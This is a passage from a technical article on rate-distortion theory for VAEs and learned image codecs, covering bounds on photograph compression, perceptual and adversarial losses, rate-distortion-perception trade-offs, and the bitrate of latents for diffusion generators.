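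Wang and Gündüz sample the label T at random, and encoding it takes only I(X;T) bits. In any number of dimensions, the total rate equals R(D) as long as the error per dimension is below every eigenvalue of every Gaussian's covariance matrix. For two equally likely Gaussians with means −5 and 5 and variance 1, R(D) at an error of 0.25 is 2.0 bits, 1 for the label and 1 for the value. The formula for a single Gaussian with the same overall variance, 26, gives 3.35 bits.

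Their scheme cannot run at rates below the rate needed to send the label. For low rates, they propose sending a randomly chosen index into a short list of fixed reconstructions. Near rate zero, a list of two reconstructions matches R(D) to first order.

These results describe the fitted mixture, which may differ from the data. Park and colleagues argue that their theory extends to any continuous source, because a mixture with enough Gaussians can approximate any density. But the number required may be very large, and the bits needed to encode the label grow with it. A mixture with one narrow Gaussian per training item falls into the finite-dataset trap, because its label takes up to log₂ n bits.

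### The gap for photographs

For photographs, only the upper bound is useful. At the values of κ needed for 256 × 256 patches, the limit of ln k makes the dual bound useless for any k that Yang and Mandt could run. Codecs could therefore be further from R(D) than the upper bound suggests, by an unknown amount.

Yang and Mandt trained VAEs on patches from COCO, a large photograph collection, and tested them on the 24 Kodak photographs, a standard test set. One model had the architecture of a leading learned codec but used Gaussian noise instead of the uniform noise that approximates rounding. Its PSNR at equal rate was on average 0.7 dB above both that codec and VTM, the reference software for the hand-designed standard VVC. A more expressive VAE with six layers of latents was 1.1 dB above the best codecs of the time. Yang and Mandt averaged PSNR over images to match published codec results,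 although a strict bound on R(D) would require averaging the squared error before converting to PSNR.

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *An Improved Upper Bound on the Rate-Distortion Function of Images*, lowered the bound with a larger VAE that has 15 layers of latents. They report the *BD-rate*, the average difference in rate between two curves at equal PSNR. Relative to VTM, the results were:

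| | Kodak | Tecnick | CLIC 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Mandt's bound | −19.3% | −22.5% | not reported |
| Duan and colleagues' bound | −31.4% | −34.5% | −31.9% |
| Best learned codec compared | −4.1% | −6.2% | −5.6% |

By 2023, the learned codecs in this comparison had closed about a fifth of the gap between VTM and the 2022 bound on Kodak, and a little over a quarter on Tecnick. But by then there was a newer bound, further away, and the best of those codecs on Kodak would have to cut its rate by another 28% to reach it.

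Much of the improvement in the bound came from larger networks. With 34 million parameters the BD-rate on Kodak was −9.0%, with 112 million it was −28.8%, and with 187 million it was −31.4%. The last increase lowered the BD-rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which could mean that the bound is approaching R(D) or that this architecture is reaching its limit. Duan and colleagues point out that relative entropy coding could turn their model directly into a codec with nearly the same performance, if the search were fast enough.

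Codecs have improved since 2023. Wang and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the latest models significantly narrow the gap to the estimated limit, with the most room for improvement at high rates, but they gave no percentage. They measured the gap against their own curve, which they call tighter than those of Yang and Mandt, NERD and the Wasserstein method. That curve leaves out the bits needed to send the variances, so it is not a valid limit.

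## Perceptual losses and realism

The bounds for photographs all use squared error, which is a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a code keeps the outline of a lawn but not the individual blades of grass, the decoder minimizes squared error by painting the lawn a uniform green. Most VAEs for images therefore add two other losses. A *perceptual loss* runs the original and the reconstruction through a network trained for another task, such as classifying photographs, and compares the network's internal features. An *adversarial loss* comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell reconstructions from real images, as in a GAN.

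### Weaker error measures need fewer bits

In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano and colleagues compare losses through their rate-distortion functions. Suppose an error measure d₂ is never more than c times the squared error, whatever the image and its reconstruction. Any noisy map with an expected squared error of at most D then has an expected d₂ of at most cD. So the maps that satisfy the limit on d₂ include all those that satisfy the limit on squared error, and possibly others. A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so

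R₂(cD) ≤ R(D),

where R₂ is the rate-distortion function for d₂.

For a perceptual loss, c = L², where L is the *Lipschitz constant* of the feature network, the most that the features can move when the image moves by a distance of 1. L is finite for the usual networks, but it describes the worst case, so the bound can be very loose for a deep network.

The saving can be large if the loss ignores part of the data. For the three-component Gaussian with variances (8, 2, 0.25), a loss that ignores the second component reduces the rate needed for an error of 1.25 from 3 bits to 1.5.

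For a purely adversarial loss with a fixed discriminator, the result is true but trivial. The loss depends only on the reconstruction, so the image that the discriminator rates highest minimises it for every input, and a decoder can always output that image without receiving any bits. The paper's inequality covers only error limits that this image already meets. In practice, the discriminator keeps learning and would soon reject a constant image, and the squared error in a mixed loss still requires information about the input.

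The inequality also doesn't determine the KL term of a VAE trained at a given β, which depends on how the loss is scaled.

### The rate falls as the neural share grows

Strano and colleagues trained VAEs on a mixture of squared error and one neural loss, plus β times the KL term. The neural loss was LPIPS, which compares features of an image classifier, a similar distance based on DINOv2, or an adversarial loss that also compared features inside the discriminator. They rescaled the gradients so that a number w between 0 and 1 set the neural loss's share. They used five values of w, and five of β from 0.1 to 5, on CelebA and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. One architecture had a single latent vector per image, and the other had a grid of latents, as in current image generators.

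The final KL term fell as w rose in every configuration tested. The lowest achievable squared error rises as the rate falls, whichever loss trained the network, so a model with a lower rate has to give up some pixel accuracy. The neural loss barely penalises much of that lost detail. The lower KL term therefore does not mean that the models compress better in the earlier sense.

Part of the effect may come from the balancing step. It divides each gradient by its recent average size, and the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the error does, so β alone no longer sets the water level. When the two gradients point in different directions, their weighted sum is also shorter than either would be at full weight, which weakens the reconstruction term for intermediate w. But this weakening cannot explain why the KL term was lowest at w = 1, where only the neural loss remains.

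### How the same rate is divided among the latents

A second set of experiments held the rate fixed, using a version of GECO to adjust β until the KL term reached 20, 60, 100 or 140. Strano and colleagues measured how unevenly the encoder spread its noise over the latent dimensions by computing the variance of the log encoder variances for each image. This score is zero when all latents have equal noise. It fell steadily as w rose, on both CelebA and Tiny-ImageNet. The effect was small at a rate of 20 because every encoder variance was already close to that of the prior.

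The linear VAE shows how a loss can do this. With variances (8, 2, 0.25) and a water level of 0.5, squared error gives encoder variances of 1/16, 1/4 and 1, and the score is 1.28. Dividing each component's squared error by its variance makes all three components matter equally, so each gets 1 bit and all three encoder variances are 1/4. The rate is still 3 bits and the score falls to zero, but the total squared error rises from 1.25 to 2.56.

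The paper's explanation is similar. If an error along latent i costs c_i, the best encoder variance is

β/(β + 2c_i),

which is the formula for the linear VAE with c_i in place of the squared decoder weight. Photographs vary mostly along a few directions, so squared error concentrates the rate there. Feature networks treat many pixel patterns as equivalent, which removes the pressure to store them exactly, and the rate spreads out.

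This account is plausible, but nobody can compute the costs c_i for a deep encoder trained with a neural loss. The paper's toy model, which has 16 latents and a fixed decoder, shows the opposite effect. Plain squared error gives its latents equal noise, while weights rising from 1 to 4 make the noise less even, with a score of 0.65 at nearly the same rate. The toy model therefore shows only that a loss can change how the noise is distributed at a fixed rate. The evidence that neural losses make the noise more even comes from the experiments.

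### Realism as a third quantity

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, treat realism separately from error. They call a codec perceptually good if its reconstructions, taken together, have nearly the same distribution as the source. The *rate-distortion-perception function* is

R(D,P) = min I(X;X̂), with E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D and divergence(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P.

The divergence can be almost any measure of the difference between two distributions. P = 0 means perfect realism. A decoder that ignores its code and outputs random photographs is perfectly realistic but has a very large error.

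The realism condition excludes some maps, so the rate can only rise or stay the same. Replacing squared error with a weaker measure admits more maps, so the rate can only fall or stay the same. An adversarial loss in a VAE has some of both effects, because it pushes the outputs towards realism and reduces the weight on squared error. The fall in the KL term is therefore compatible with the rise in the rate-distortion curve.

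Suppose a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the decoder receives no bits. A decoder that always answers tails gets 10% of the tosses wrong. A realistic decoder must answer heads 10% of the time, and it can only do so at random, so it gets 18% wrong.

Blau and Michaeli proved that, at a given rate, requiring perfect realism at most doubles the squared error. A decoder can stay within this bound by outputting a random draw from the distribution of the source given the code. Such draws have exactly the distribution of the source. Given the code, the original and the draw are independent and have the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the conditional variance. The conditional variance is the error of the best guess, the conditional mean.

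Blau and Michaeli's trade-off between distortion and realism also applies to distances between deep features, so a perceptual loss does not guarantee realism. When they trained a small codec on MNIST with such a distance, minimising it alone gave poor-looking digits at low rates, and enforcing realism increased the distance.

R(D,P) includes a divergence term because of an assumption about human perception. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* instead derives the term from a bound like the ELBO, by letting the decoder produce any acceptable version of an image rather than the original.

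### The price of realism for a Gaussian

The optimal reconstruction of a Gaussian value has variance σ² − D. At 1 bit this is 0.75σ², so the reconstructions vary less than the data. In images, this effect looks like excessive smoothness.

To find the least error with the full variance, let X̂ be Gaussian with variance σ² and correlation ρ with X. The mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, so a rate of R allows ρ = √(1 − 2^(−2R)). The error is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or

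2σ²(1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R))).

At 1 bit, requiring the reconstruction to have the same distribution as the source raises the mean squared error from 0.25σ² to 0.268σ². To meet this requirement, the decoder only has to multiply the ordinary reconstruction by 1/√0.75 ≈ 1.155. In the linear VAE for a standard normal value with θ = 0.25, this raises the decoder weight from 0.866 to 1 and leaves the encoder and the KL term unchanged.

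In *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that one encoder is enough for every compromise between error and realism at a given rate, if the source is Gaussian and the code covers long blocks. They measured realism by the squared *Wasserstein distance*, the least mean squared movement that turns one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with the same mean, it is the squared difference of their standard deviations. At 1 bit, the ordinary reconstruction has a standard deviation of 0.866σ, so its squared distance from the source is (1 − 0.866)²σ² = 0.018σ². Perfect realism increases the error by the same amount.

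Chen and Khisti (2026) report in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* that, among sources of the same variance, the Gaussian is the worst case for squared error and Wasserstein distance at every level of realism. At 1 bit, any source of variance σ² therefore allows perfect realism with an error of at most 0.268σ².

### The role of shared randomness

The figure of 0.268 can require the sender and receiver to share random numbers. Without them, a deterministic decoder at 1 bit per value has only 2^n possible outputs for a block of n values. Someone who examined whole blocks could recognise that they come from a short list. The decoder can hide this by adding its own noise, but the encoder doesn't know that noise and cannot allow for it. According to Chen and Khisti, the least error is then exactly twice the ordinary one. The table gives the errors for a standard normal value:

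| Bits per value | No demand for realism | Realistic, shared randomness | Realistic blocks, no shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0157 | 0.031 |

With shared randomness, requiring realism increases the error substantially only at low rates, and at 2 bits the increase is less than 2%. Without shared randomness, it doubles the error (a 3 dB increase) at every rate. If realism only has to hold for each value separately, and not for the block as a whole, the smaller error from the shared-randomness case is achievable without shared randomness.

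Lei and colleagues designed lattice codecs for both cases. In one design the sender and receiver share a random offset, as in dithered quantization, and in the other only the decoder adds noise. They proved that for Gaussian values in long blocks, the first design achieves R(D,P) and the second achieves the limit of twice the error under perfect realism. In their experiments, codecs improved with more shared randomness and with better lattices. Many practical codecs that aim for realism use neither kind of noise.

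### Every component gets some bits

Reverse water-filling gives no bits to components whose variance is below the water level. Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* that when the limits on error and realism are both active, every component instead gets a positive rate, and the water levels differ between components.

The reason is clearest for perfect realism. A component of variance λ that gets no bits must still appear in the output with variance λ, so the decoder invents it at random and the error is 2λ. A small rate of R nats reduces this error by about 2λ√(2R). The square root rises infinitely steeply at zero, so the first fraction of a bit is always worth spending. For the variances (8, 2, 0.25) and 3 bits in total, the best allocations are:

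| Variance | Bits, squared error only | Error | Bits, perfect realism | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.578 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.546 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.316 |
| Total | 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.44 |

Keeping the old allocation of 2, 1 and 0 bits while requiring realism would give an error of 1.54. Moving a tenth of a bit to the smallest component removes about a third of the extra error that realism causes. In photographs, the low-variance components are mostly fine texture. A codec trained for squared error leaves this texture out, while a realistic codec has to produce some, and a few bits about the actual texture help place it correctly.

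### Latents for image generators

When a diffusion model generates images through a VAE, extra bits in the latents reduce the reconstruction error but give the diffusion model more to learn.

Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Latents (UL)*, measured this trade-off directly at Google DeepMind. Their encoder outputs a latent without noise, and the system adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. A diffusion model serves as the prior and trains together with the encoder, so its loss gives an upper bound on the bits in the latents. The decoder is another diffusion model. A factor on the decoder's loss controls the bitrate, and raising it has the same effect as lowering β. After this stage, they froze the encoder and trained new generators of two sizes on the latents. The results on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels were:

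| Factor on decoder loss | Bits per pixel | PSNR (dB) | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID, small model | Generation FID, medium model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.035 | 25.7 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.059 | 27.6 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 1.7 | 0.083 | 28.9 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 0.101 | 29.6 | 0.31 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| 2.1 | 0.116 | 30.1 | 0.27 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

From the first row to the last, the code grows from about 9,200 to 30,400 bits per image and the squared error falls by a factor of nearly 3. The small generator gets steadily worse as the rate rises, so its true optimum may be below the lowest rate in the table. The medium generator does best at 0.059 bits per pixel, although its results in the first three rows differ little. Larger generators can therefore use more bits, and Heek and colleagues suggest looking for scaling laws that would predict the best bitrate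 for a given training budget.

The number of latent channels mattered much less than the bitrate. The generation FID was 1.76, 1.60 and 1.77 with 16, 32 and 64 channels, but the reconstructions were poor with 4 or 8 channels.

In another of their comparisons, an autoencoder with a fixed normal prior had a KL term of 0.39 bits per dimension, but a diffusion model trained afterwards on the same latents needed only 0.26. At least a third of the KL term therefore came from mismatch with the normal prior. Training with a diffusion prior from the start gave nearly the same reconstruction FID at 0.079 bits per dimension and improved the generation FID from 2.5 to 1.4.

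The decoder's loss also gives less weight to fine detail, so the training loss is lower when the decoder invents such detail than when the latents carry it. Heek and colleagues acknowledge that low-rate latents may simply move part of the modelling into the decoder. Their diffusion decoder takes about ten times as much computation to run as one trained with an adversarial loss, so a better FID at a lower bitrate requires more computation in decoding.

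Bitrate is not the only property that matters. Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing in the Right Space*, trained 86 autoencoders in three families and several diffusion models on their latents. Within each family the reconstruction quality was similar, but the generation quality varied widely. One of the best predictors was a quantity that they call velocity irreducible variance, which is easiest to explain by how such generators train:

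1. Draw a random noise vector and a latent, and mix them in random proportions.
2. Train the network to predict the difference between the latent and the noise from the mixture alone.
3. Many pairs can produce the same mixture, so even a perfect network can predict only the average difference. The variance around that average is irreducible.

If the latents for one class of images are Gaussian with variances λ_i along their principal directions, the irreducible variance, averaged over all proportions, is (π/2) Σ √λ_i. For two latents with a total variance of 2, an equal split gives 3.14, while a split into 1.9 and 0.1 gives 2.66. So at a fixed total, uneven variances should make the latents easier to learn. Across the 43 autoencoders of the main family, the measure correlated at 0.87 with the generation FID of one diffusion model. A regression on two other properties, how well the latents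 separate the classes and how they are organised in space, explained 91% of the variation in FID. These are correlations between autoencoders that differ in several ways at once, and Zhong and colleagues did not report bitrates.

How information is spread over spatial frequencies also matters. *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders* (2025) found too much high-frequency content in the latents of current autoencoders, especially those with many channels. Diffusion models generate coarse structure before fine detail, and the paper suggests that the excess high frequencies disrupt this order. Fine-tuning an autoencoder so that downsampled latents decode to a downsampled image lowered the FID on ImageNet by 19%.

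The KL weight therefore affects generation through more than the number of bits. In *SpeeDiff*'s sweep, an intermediate weight gave the best images, and the encoder's noise grew steadily with the weight. Strano and colleagues did not train generators on their latents, so it is unknown whether the more even encoder noise under neural losses helps generation. Zhong and colleagues found that uneven variances help, but those variances describe the spread of latents across images of a class, not the encoder's noise around the latent of a single image.
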